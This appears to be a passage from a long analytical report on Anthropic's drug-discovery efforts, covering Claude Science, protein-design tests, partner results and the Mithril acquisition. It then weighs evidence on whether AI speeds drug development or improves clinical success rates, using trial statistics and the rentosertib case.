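The courts have since split. On 27 August, Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal rule. The Pentagon can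 therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A drug company with a military research contract would have to keep Claude out of that project.

HHS, by contrast, announced plans in October to give Anthropic a contract without competing bids, so that HHS staff could keep using Claude after a $1 introductory deal expired at the end of the month, according to *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026).

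## What has Anthropic done in drug research since the purchase?

Since April 2026, Anthropic has released a research tool called Claude Science, built its own biology laboratory, bought a second biotech company and begun developing drugs for rare muscle diseases. Its first human trial could start in late 2028 at the earliest. Anthropic and its partners report faster work and some promising laboratory results, but most published numbers don't show how much of the gain came from Claude. The fullest accounts of this work don't name any of Coefficient Bio's founders.

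### Claude Science and the first in-house programs

Anthropic introduced Claude Science at an event in San Francisco in June. Claude Science combines the databases, lab tools and computing power that researchers usually use across dozens of programs, according to MedCity News (2026). A scientist can give it one instruction, such as to screen for a promising compound, and Claude does the analysis, runs the computing jobs and returns the results.

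Anthropic's earlier connectors mostly let Claude fetch records from other companies' software. Claude Science runs on a lab's own laptop, Linux machine or computing cluster, so large or sensitive datasets can stay there. According to R&D World, Claude receives only the context it needs for each step. A company therefore doesn't have to upload a whole patient database, but the context for one step could still reveal which drug target the company is working on. Anthropic released Claude Science in beta to paying subscribers.

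Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, thinks tools like this could cut the time needed to bring a drug to market from about 12 years to seven or eight, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions*. That cut of 33% to 42% would be large for one drug but far short of the tenfold acceleration that Anthropic's biology team is aiming for. Narasimhan also expects the tools to improve the odds of approval. He made these forecasts when the tool had just come out.

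Alongside Claude Science, Eric Kauderer-Abrams and Jonah Cool announced that Anthropic would run its own drug discovery program, targeting neglected diseases that traditional drug companies wouldn't pursue. Anthropic believed in "the power of tight feedback loops", as quoted in AI Magazine's *Anthropic*, and saw "no substitute" for trying to develop drugs itself. This reasoning fits the training problem Kauderer-Abrams had described in May.

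Global health experts use "neglected" for infections such as sleeping sickness, which mainly affect poor people in tropical countries. Investors also use it for diseases with too few patients to interest a large company. Anthropic's plans leaned towards rare diseases from the start, and *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported in July that the company was also giving grants for rare-disease research.

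Drugs for rare diseases can be profitable. The US gives companies that develop them tax credits and seven years without direct competition, and insurers sometimes pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year per patient. Anthropic's choice of rare diseases is therefore weaker evidence of a charitable motive than a program on sleeping sickness would be. The evidence will be stronger if Anthropic takes on diseases with no prospect of profit or sells its drugs cheaply.

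### Testing Claude as a protein designer

The best-documented experiment of this period tested whether Claude could design new proteins by itself. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), published on 18 August, describes an attempt to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a target. The researchers reported results for 15 targets, most of them common benchmarks in protein design.

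Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, generated structures and sequences, improved them over several rounds, and picked 30 designs per target. It did this with specialized protein models that anyone can download. Anthropic's staff approved network access and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific advice after the start. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

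| Model and setup | Limits | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU hours in total | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU hours in total | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, each target separately | 24 hours, 2,500 GPU hours per target | 35.1% |

In total, 354 of 1,320 designs bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. Anthropic thinks working on one target at a time helped. But the single-target sessions also had more than twice as much computing power per target and included two targets that the joint sessions left out, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from working on one target at a time.

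Anthropic compares these rates with 10% to 15% in typical projects, a range it took from a public collection of designs by other groups, which had different budgets and a different mix of targets. The comparison is fairer for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, because Adaptyv had held a competition on it. Mythos Preview had a 40% rate for RBX1, compared with 3.7% for the entrants, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning design.

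A better control would have been a fixed script that ran the same public models with the same computing budget but without Claude. If the script also reached 25%, the result would be mostly due to the models and the hardware. The prompt may have contributed too. It was about 30,000 tokens long, the length of a short book, and experts had put a good deal of advice into it.

Anthropic was fairly open about what Claude did badly:

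- None of its 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, a smooth bacterial protein with little to hold on to, was confirmed as a binder.
- It found only three binders for BBF-14, an artificial protein, and all three were fairly weak.
- Mythos Preview failed on TNFα, the inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks. The generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

Minibinders are also not a standard type of drug, as Anthropic acknowledges, and tight binding is only the first step in making a drug. The results are still impressive for a general model, because Claude had to design each protein from scratch, which is much harder than the antibody redesign behind Frey's 70% at Genentech.

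The same publication describes a smaller test in chemistry. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's check of one compound. The laboratory had used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which helps chemists confirm a molecule's structure, and a second technique that measures purity. Claude returned its results in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. When Anthropic added a follow-up measurement, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had.

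The time saving is smaller than it looks. The laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for each NMR spectrum, while Claude took 23 minutes. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, but much of that delay may have been time in a queue. Claude could usefully shorten the wait and write the report, but one sample can't show how often it would make a mistake and fail to catch it.

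On 27 August, Anthropic released an early version of MHS, a hardware standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment. *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that researchers working with Genentech used MHS to connect automatic pipettes, a robotic arm and measuring instruments, then ran an automated test of protein concentration. The test is routine, so the achievement was getting the machines to work together. The same day, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, and up to $50,000 of Claude use for eligible projects.

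### Novo Nordisk and the Bay Area laboratory

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, agreed in September to use Claude Science. The company wants to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company", as Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*. It had already used Claude to write clinical study documents, and the new agreement moves its use of Claude closer to the research itself. The day after the agreement, Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted organizations access to its models with looser biology safeguards.

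Reuters reported on the wet lab two days after the Novo announcement. SynBioBeta had already written about Anthropic building wet labs, following Kauderer-Abrams's talk in May, so the news was less surprising than the word "quietly" in the Reuters headline suggests.

Anthropic's own laboratory should mainly help it learn faster. Outside companies tested the August proteins, and Anthropic said such testing still takes weeks. With its own equipment, Anthropic can quickly repeat a surprising measurement and keep a record of failed experiments. Scientists rarely publish their failures, but a model needs examples of them to learn which ideas don't work.

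Having one laboratory won't free Anthropic from relying on outside partners. In *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, 刘 (2026) reports that an employee of XtalPi, a Chinese AI drug company, told the business news outlet Yicai that AI companies lack both private experimental data and the facilities to make and test molecules. The employee considered it unrealistic for them to build a complete set of laboratories and expected them to work with specialists instead. XtalPi could be one of those specialists, so it benefits if people believe this. But Anthropic has kept working with outside laboratories and drug companies, which supports the argument.

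### Three partnerships on designing molecules

On 27 October, Anthropic published results from research partnerships with six organizations and said it planned to expand the work. Three of the partners used Claude to design or improve molecules, and the others used it for documents and planning. Anthropic also said it had learned what it needed to improve in Claude.

The numbers below come mainly from *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, 龙's detailed Chinese account of the report. Most of its comparisons are with an older molecule or with the time a job usually takes, so they don't show what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude.

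Generate Biomedicines works on CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's T cells, a kind of immune cell, and add a gene for a receptor that recognizes cancer. The treatment works well against some blood cancers but less well against solid tumors. Six of the company's scientists used Claude Code to redesign a key stretch of the therapy's genetic instructions. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells carrying it made about ten times as many receptors. The cells also killed tumor cells more efficiently and stayed active longer.

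Shorter instructions are useful because the viruses that usually carry them into cells have limited room. More receptors can help, but T cells with too many sometimes switch on before they meet a cancer cell and become exhausted, or they attack healthy tissue that carries a little of the target. The longer activity in this experiment makes exhaustion less of a worry, but only animal studies and human trials can show how serious the risk to healthy tissue is. It would also be easier to judge the result if we knew how many of Claude's designs failed, because a good design is less impressive if it was the best of hundreds than if it was the best of a few.

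Divergence Labs is developing a drug for food allergies. People with an allergy have antibodies called IgE attached to certain immune cells, which release histamine when the IgE binds to the food. The company wants a drug that strips IgE off these cells and has one arm that holds on to it. Claude turned this goal into a detailed plan and generated about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, with almost no help. In early screening, three designs bound IgE and 20 removed it from cells, including three that did better than the current standard drug.

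Calculating a success rate from the 23 successes requires knowing how many designs the laboratory tested. The rate would be below 0.1% if it tested all 35,000, but almost 8% if it tested 300. The standard drug is probably omalizumab (Xolair), which mainly captures IgE before it reaches the cells, so it is a fairly undemanding benchmark for removing IgE from them. Divergence still has to combine the two functions in one molecule that is safe and easy to manufacture.

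BigHat Biosciences, which already had an automated laboratory and its own AI, made and tested about 1,010 variants of its drug candidates in ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reanalyzed the raw data and changed the experiments and the measurements they were optimizing. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original. Another candidate, aimed at cancer cells, stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher, and a third clumped more than 100 times more slowly.

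The changes to stability and clumping may be more valuable than the tighter binding, because an antibody that clumps is hard to store and can provoke an immune reaction. Frey and Stanton's lab-in-the-loop project at Genentech had already achieved tenfold gains in binding without Claude.

Picking the best of 1,010 variants also exaggerates the improvement. If all of them were equally good and each measurement was typically off by a factor of two, the highest measurement would still be about nine times the average. Laboratories guard against this by measuring their best candidates again, and a gain that persists across repeated measurements is real. To find out what Claude added, BigHat would have to improve the same molecules with its older system, using the same number of tests.

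### Three partnerships on documents and planning

Enveda's results are easier to judge because people had reviewed the same documents without Claude. Its manufacturing chemists spent up to 75% of their time on documents, so the company built a system that uses Claude to flag possible problems in manufacturing files. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, and in one run it flagged seven more that they had missed. The review took 2.8 hours with Claude, including the time people spent checking its work, compared with 25.9 hours without it.

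Eleven known problems are too few to show that Claude rarely misses anything. A system that catches only 80% of problems would find all 11 about 9% of the time. False alarms matter too, although judging by the 2.8 hours, there probably weren't enough to cause much extra work.

Enveda's reviewers used to spend an average of 88 seconds on each page and now spend less than ten, so they can no longer be reading every page carefully. This makes them less likely to notice a problem that Claude overlooks. Enveda could measure this risk by planting known errors in its files and counting how many go unnoticed.

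Claude also drafted two major regulatory documents for Enveda. One took four hours, whereas people usually need about three months for similar work, though a regulator will mainly care whether the document is correct. The two times may not cover the same work, since three months would normally include waiting for data and several rounds of corrections.

The Column Group, a venture capital firm, wants to know whether cheaper and faster research would persuade investors to back riskier drugs. It is setting up a company called Pleiades, where a small team would run more programs than usual, and more complex ones. The company's first Claude skill is for assessing whether a drug target is worth pursuing. It has been used on 45 pairs of targets and diseases, but it will take years to learn whether the assessments were right.

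Bristol Myers Squibb, the newest of the six partners, uses Claude to analyze plans for early clinical trials and estimate their chance of success. Michael Pourdehnad, a senior vice president there, said a single prompt produced a full first analysis that would normally take people several days. The company plans to expand the work in 2027. Comparing Claude's estimates with those from a simple statistical model would be useful, because such models did well in CT Open.

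Liu points out that none of this can prove that AI raises the success rate of clinical trials. The partners tested molecules and documents, and a molecule that binds ten times as tightly may still not help patients.

### Mithril Medicine

Anthropic also revealed on 27 October that in July it had bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee, for an undisclosed price. Mithril's two projects became some of Anthropic's first in-house drug programs, so the first diseases Anthropic has named as targets come from Mithril's work and not from Coefficient Bio's.

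Cody Tranbarger, the founder of the one-person company Mithril, had worked on biotech deals at Goldman Sachs and led investments in genetic medicine at Casdin Capital, according to Cure Rare Disease's *Cody Tranbarger*. He also co-founded a gene-writing company, Revision Bio. Atlas Venture, a firm that creates and funds biotech companies, helped him start Mithril in 2025 and gave it seed money.

Mithril works on two inherited childhood diseases, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and α-dystroglycanopathy. In a healthy muscle, a group of proteins anchors each cell to the supporting material around it. Tranbarger (2025) had described this anchor in *Dancing with the DGC*, an essay for a biotech investing blog. Both diseases weaken the connection, so ordinary movement damages the muscle. Mithril's approach is a bispecific antibody, whose arms bind to different things. One arm attaches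 to the muscle cell and the other to the supporting material, forming a bridge between them.

Tranbarger chose the direction of the research and judged the results, while 11 outside laboratories did the experiments. Claude helped coordinate the laboratories by organizing contracts, tracking progress, drafting emails, processing data and planning experiments. Small biotech companies, often with only a handful of staff, were hiring outside laboratories long before language models existed, but it is new that one person could manage so many. Tranbarger calls this a "pipeline-in-a-person".

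Mithril went from an idea to early mouse results for the LAMA2 disease in less than 18 months. Mice on the highest dose scored about twice as high as untreated mice on grip and some other measures of muscle strength. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one mouse on the highest dose.

The deaths alone are weak evidence. If the high-dose group also had eight mice, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 28% of the time. The strength measurements are more convincing because they include every surviving mouse and the antibody was designed to strengthen muscle. An independent laboratory should still repeat the experiment with more animals, without telling the people who measure the mice which ones received the drug.

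Tranbarger has joined Anthropic, where he continues both projects and plans to start others on rare diseases. If the results stay good, the first human trial could begin in late 2028, more than three years after he founded Mithril, and the trials would probably take several more years. Claude may have saved a small company a lot of hiring, but this program will not come close to the goal of cutting drug development to a tenth of its usual length.

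Anthropic's reasons for buying Mithril are clearer than its reasons for paying $400 million for Coefficient Bio. Mithril had two drug projects, animal data and a founder who had already shown how he used Claude. The two purchases can't be fully compared because Mithril's price is unknown. But the Mithril purchase suggests that Coefficient Bio's team, however good, did not bring drug candidates that Anthropic could develop itself.

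### What did Coefficient Bio's team contribute?

The articles by 龙, 刘 and 凤凰网 detail the October results and name Tranbarger, but don't mention Frey, Stanton, Theologis or Hong. The main text of Anthropic's August publication doesn't name any of the scientists who ran the protein test. The April reports show where the team went but not what it has done since.

Some of the work closely matches the founders' skills. The BigHat project, for example, aimed to improve antibodies with AI, as Frey and Stanton's research had, and BigHat had helped develop Stanton's LaMBO method. The hardware demonstration involved Genentech, their former employer. Somebody who knew protein design well must have written the long prompt for the August test.

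The planning work matches The Information's description of Coefficient Bio's platform even more closely. Pleiades uses Claude to assess drug targets, and Bristol Myers Squibb uses it to plan trials. Anthropic is also developing AI agents to help scientists at different stages of drug development, according to 刘's account of its prospectus.

All of this evidence is circumstantial. BigHat and Genentech are obvious partners for any company in this field, and Anthropic was already training Claude in biology before the purchase. It has also hired other experts. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reported that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, recently left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Coefficient's founders have probably contributed to some of the partnerships, but outsiders can't tell which ones or how much.

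OpenAI later made a similar deal, announcing on 20 October that it was buying Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents coordinate complicated drug projects. They can, for example, track experiments and work out how a manufacturing delay would affect a trial. OpenAI planned to combine this technology with GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. The deal makes Anthropic's interest in a planning company look less unusual, but it is little help in judging whether $400 million was a fair price for Coefficient Bio.

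### Does Anthropic now compete with its customers?

Drug companies have reason to worry about a supplier that also develops drugs. After the launch of Claude Science, EMARKETER warned that Anthropic could become a competitive threat, though it thought it was too early for sweeping conclusions. By the end of September, nine of the world's ten largest drug companies were Anthropic customers. Each had paid at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months, according to the prospectus figures in 刘's article. That minimum is tiny for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on research, so most of them could probably leave without much trouble if they stopped trusting Anthropic.

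Kauderer-Abrams and Cool answered the objection when they announced the program. They said Anthropic would choose diseases that traditional drug companies wouldn't pursue, and would use the experience to improve the tools it sells to those companies. Anthropic executives gave the health news site STAT a similar answer. Mithril's projects fit this promise reasonably well, since both concern very rare childhood diseases with few treatments.

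Even with this promise, Anthropic could come into conflict with its customers. Two of them, AstraZeneca and Sanofi, already work on rare diseases. AstraZeneca paid $39 billion for the rare-disease company Alexion in 2021, and Sanofi has had a large rare-disease business since it bought Genzyme in 2011. Anthropic also plans to expand its drug work, and if Claude turns out to be good at finding drugs for the most profitable diseases, shareholders may eventually ask why the company avoids them.

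Confidential information is a bigger problem than competing products. Bristol Myers Squibb has Claude analyze private data about its drugs, and other customers may ask it about targets they haven't disclosed. A competitor could learn a lot from those questions alone. Keeping datasets on the customer's own computers reduces the risk, and contracts can forbid Anthropic from using what customers send. Anthropic could go further by keeping its drug developers away from customer records and letting an outside auditor check that it does.

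So far, the objection doesn't seem to have lost Anthropic much business. Novo Nordisk signed its agreement more than two months after Anthropic announced its own drug program, and Bristol Myers Squibb plans to do more with Claude next year. Their attitude could change if Anthropic starts work on a disease that matters to them. For now, Anthropic's drug programs are a greater risk to its shareholders than to its customers. The prospectus lists laboratory safety, regulation and failed research as risks, but Anthropic has not disclosed how much it spends on life sciences or earns from them.

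## Can AI make drug development faster or more successful?

AI can shorten the work before human trials by a year or more, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes a drug more likely to work in patients. Trials account for most of the time, money and failure in drug development. Better planning, which Coefficient Bio was trying to automate, could in principle help more than faster design, but so far there is even less clinical evidence for it.

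### Where the time, money and failures fall

About one in fifteen drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market. Norstella, a drug-industry data company, puts the rate at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023 in *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* In Vivo's account of the same analysis, published under the same title, gives the sample as 10,954 programs and the rate three years earlier as 7.9%.

| Stage | Share that pass | Left from 100 that enter Phase I | Lost at this stage |
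|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 47 | 53 |
| Phase II | 28% | 13 | 34 |
| Phase III | 55% | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Regulatory review | 92% | 6.7 | 0.6 |

Phase I removes the most drugs, but failures get more expensive at each later stage. The Phase I success rate has fallen from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three-year window. Norstella attributes the fall partly to biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body such as the level of a protein in the blood. That part of the fall is good news, because biomarkers let a company see early that a drug isn't having the desired effect and stop before the larger trials. Companies are also trying to treat harder diseases, and they drop drugs when a competitor gets too far ahead.

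Estimates of what it costs to develop a drug depend on what researchers include. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated an average of $173 million for 2000 to 2018, counting only the successful drug. Including drugs that failed raised the average to $516 million, so failures made up two-thirds of that total. Also including the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, raised it to $879 million.

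Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* gives a much higher figure of $2.67 billion for 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. The figure covers 20 of the largest drug companies and includes their failed drugs. Part of the increase came from a 4.6% fall in the number of late-stage drugs, which spread the spending over fewer drugs.

Human trials are also getting slower. The median length of clinical development rose from 8.9 years in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success*, 2026) to 10 years in 2025 (IQVIA, *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval*, 2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between trials grew by three months (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026). Drug companies were adopting AI during this time, so any time it saved was too small to show up in the industry's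 totals.

### Rentosertib

The most informative clinical test so far has been of rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its maker, the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, used AI to help find both the drug's target and the molecule. One program searched data on gene activity and proteins and pointed to TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring and inflammation. Another generated molecules that could block it.

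Insilico took about 18 months to get from target discovery to a preclinical candidate, then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers (*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*). Reaching a candidate usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

The Phase IIa trial then enrolled 71 patients in China. Neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. Seventeen took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The trial lasted 12 weeks and mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

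Patients on 60 mg gained an average of 98.4 mL, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of averages that fit the data reasonably well, were 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo.

Some later accounts overstate this result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but it is the change within the treated group. The difference between the groups was 118.7 mL, with a range of about −10 to 250 mL by a rough calculation from the two intervals, which just includes no effect. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three small groups, and the best of three will tend to look better than it really is.

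The safety results are reassuring at the lower doses and less clear at the highest, 60 mg. Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, but the groups are too small to tell whether the drug caused the difference. Liver problems and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that worsens over years. In a trial of another drug for scarring lung diseases, the higher dose slowed the loss of lung capacity until week 10. By week 26, those patients were losing capacity faster than the control group, at 158 mL compared with 64 mL (*Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*).

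Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the rentosertib trial, told Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that the drug brought no extra benefit to patients already taking one of the two standard treatments. Those treatments will soon get cheaper as their patents expire, so a new drug that can't add to them would struggle to sell. Cruwys also said that Insilico had used the same kinds of data and disease models as everyone else, and that this approach had produced no new IPF drug in 14 years.

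That last criticism is a little too harsh on the field. AJMC (2025) reported in May that nerandomilast, from the German company Boehringer Ingelheim, had slowed the loss of lung function over 52 weeks in a Phase III trial of 1,177 patients, most of whom were already on standard treatment. Rentosertib will have to compete with this drug too.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose in its Phase III trial. The trial is due to enroll 320 patients across China and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Drug Target Review. That should be enough to confirm a gap of 119 mL, if the gap is real and lasts. If enrollment takes the industry's typical 16.3 months, the last patient will finish in about January 2029. Insilico had hoped to start this trial in 2025, so it lost time between trials despite designing its drug unusually quickly.

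A second Phase IIa trial is meant to enroll 60 patients in the United States (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). The FDA has been reluctant to approve drugs tested only in China, so Insilico will probably need a larger American or international trial as well.

Other AI companies have had clear failures. Schrödinger, which makes software for designing molecules, stopped work on its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Recursion, which uses AI to analyze images of cells, dropped REC-994, its drug for a rare disease of blood vessels in the brain, in May 2025. Brain scans had shown a promising trend after a year, but the trend disappeared when Recursion followed the patients for longer.

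### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

AI-discovered drugs seem to do better than other drugs in Phase I, but nobody can yet tell whether they do better in Phase II. The best-known count comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and covers about two dozen molecules. Between 80% and 90% passed Phase I, and about 40% passed Phase II. Jayanth concludes in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, on BCG's website, that AI's benefits are beginning to appear in trials.

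Whether the 40% success rate is an improvement depends on the benchmark. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, treats 40% as the industry's ordinary rate and concludes that AI has made almost no difference. PitchBook is more hopeful. It compares the 40% with an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook's benchmark is better supported, since it is close to Norstella's 28%.

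But PitchBook counted only ten completed trials, so 40% means four successes. If AI made no difference and each drug had a 28% chance of success, four or more out of ten would still succeed about 30% of the time. Researchers would need results from roughly 115 drugs to show reliably that AI had raised the rate from 28% to 40%.

The IQVIA Institute made a more careful comparison, checking that each program had really used AI and measuring it against others at companies of similar size. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a Phase I success rate of 75% for the AI programs at small companies over the latest three years, well above their peers. In Phase II they did about as well as their peers, and too few had reached Phase III to judge. Roland warns that the sample is small and that success rates across the industry haven't changed.

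The Phase II result is more encouraging than it sounds, because if AI had only been helping weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. Still, 75% is about what the whole industry achieved in 2006–08. A drug also counts as passing when its company decides to continue, and a startup that has told investors its AI works may be slower to give up on its first drug.

Companies also use the term "AI-discovered" in different ways. It may mean that AI found the target, designed the molecule, or suggested a new disease for an old drug. Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill it later sold to Takeda, with Schrödinger's software, which combines physics simulations with machine learning. The pill succeeded in Phase III, the last stage of trials, in late 2025. If it counts as AI-discovered, then an AI-discovered drug has already passed that stage. Insilico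 calls rentosertib the first "generative AI-driven" drug to reach Phase III, a narrower term that lets it leave out zasocitinib.

Zasocitinib's target was also well known, and Bristol Myers Squibb already sold a drug that blocks it. Most of the programs in IQVIA's sample also used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already understood. Starting with such targets is sensible, but drugs aimed at them are less likely to cause unexpected problems in Phase I, so the higher success rate may be partly due to the choice of target.

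Claims about speed need the same care. In an early and widely quoted demonstration, AI designed molecules to block a protein called DDR1. The work relied heavily on what chemists already knew about the protein. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the timeline also left out the time spent developing the model.

### The argument that trials are the bottleneck

Skeptics say that faster design can't change much, because it affects only the cheapest and shortest part of the process. ProMarket argues that clinical trials, including the failed ones, account for most of the cost of a new drug. The table provides a check on the argument about time, using a rough assumption of five years of work before human trials and IQVIA's median of ten years after that.

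| Scenario | Before human trials | Clinical development | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | – |
| AI halves the early work | 2.5 years | 10 years | 12.5 years | 17% |
| The early work takes no time at all | 0 | 10 years | 10 years | 33% |
| Early work as usual, trials a quarter shorter | 5 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years | 17% |

Even instant design would leave ten years to go, far short of Anthropic's tenfold goal.

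The other half of the argument is that researchers mostly don't know which targets matter. A well-designed molecule will still fail if its target has little to do with the disease. *Need for NAMs*, a review of 25 publications on failure rates since 1963, found that most drugs entering trials failed throughout that period. *Six decades of evidence*, a later reply to a critic by the same researchers, put the failure rate at about 80% to 91% and attributed about 77% of the reported failures to biological causes, such as a drug that doesn't work in people.

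Better tools haven't so far made drug research more productive, measured by the number of new drugs per billion dollars spent. Adjusted for inflation, that number has halved about every nine years since 1950 (*Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*). Researchers call this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law on the steady improvement of computer chips. During this time chemists gained automated screening and computer modeling, and biologists learned to read genomes, so skeptics can reasonably ask why AI should be different.

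The skeptics are right about the timeline but underrate the value of saving time early. If AI shortens the early stage of development by 2.5 years, all the later income arrives 2.5 years sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that makes the project worth about 27% more on the day it begins. Patients also get the drug earlier, though it would be the same drug, with the same chance of failing.

### The reply: AI could prevent the failures

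Optimists reply that, besides designing molecules, AI could help companies pick better targets, find the patients most likely to respond, and design trials that give a clear answer.

The next table shows why it matters where the improvement occurs. It uses the illustrative trial costs from the earlier example ($60 million for Phase II and $200 million for Phase III) and adds $20 million for Phase I.

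| Phase I success | Phase II success | Approvals per 100 drugs | Trial spending per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 28% | 6.7 | $1.12 billion |
| 75% | 28% | 10.6 | $1.01 billion |
| 47% | 40% | 9.5 | $0.90 billion |

AI seems to have improved Phase I success, but raising it to the level in IQVIA's sample would cut the cost per approved drug by only 10%, because most of the extra drugs that get through Phase I would then fail in more expensive trials. Raising Phase II success to 40%, which AI has not yet been shown to do, would cut the cost by 19%, even though fewer drugs would be approved than with the Phase I improvement.

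There is good evidence that choosing the right target matters. Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetics linked their target to the disease. But this is evidence for using genetics, and to improve on it, AI would have to find good targets that a geneticist with a database would miss. Rentosertib is the clearest test of whether AI can do that, so its Phase III result will be more informative than another dozen Phase I successes against familiar targets.

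There is less evidence on trial design. In IQVIA's sample, AI chose the disease or the group of patients in only a small share of programs. In the tests of planning described earlier, simple statistical models often predicted trial results as well as language models did. Anthropic's partners have reported promising results, but only from laboratory work and work with documents.

AI might also shorten clinical trials. Brian O'Dwyer, who runs clinical development at IQVIA, argues in Applied Clinical Trials that it could help most with the idle time between trials, by getting decisions, staff and paperwork ready sooner. It could also search medical records for suitable patients. If AI cut enrollment time by a third in each of three trials, it would save about 16 months. IQVIA sells these services, though O'Dwyer also says that technology can't fix overworked trial sites. Deloitte found that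 AI's promised savings had not yet appeared at scale, which it blamed on companies running isolated pilot projects.

The main disagreement is about why drugs fail. Groenen, a critic of *Need for NAMs*, suggested that many drugs fail because of decisions made during clinical development, and that high failure rates may be an economic equilibrium. The researchers replied in *Six decades of evidence* that his evidence doesn't establish either point. If Groenen is right about the decisions, a good AI planner could prevent many failures without new discoveries in biology. But if most drugs fail because nobody understands the disease, a planner can mainly help companies abandon them sooner.

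If Groenen's economic point is right, companies with better tools may take on harder diseases, as the investors behind Pleiades hope to do with Claude. The success rate could then stay low while patients get more useful drugs. A flat success rate over the next few years therefore wouldn't prove that AI had failed, though it would make the optimists' case much harder to test.

### What regulators accept

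Regulators require AI-designed drugs to pass the same trials as any other drug. The FDA's main document on AI in drug development is a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. Pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* explains that the draft covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made, but not AI used in drug discovery. A company therefore doesn't have to justify how its AI designed a molecule.

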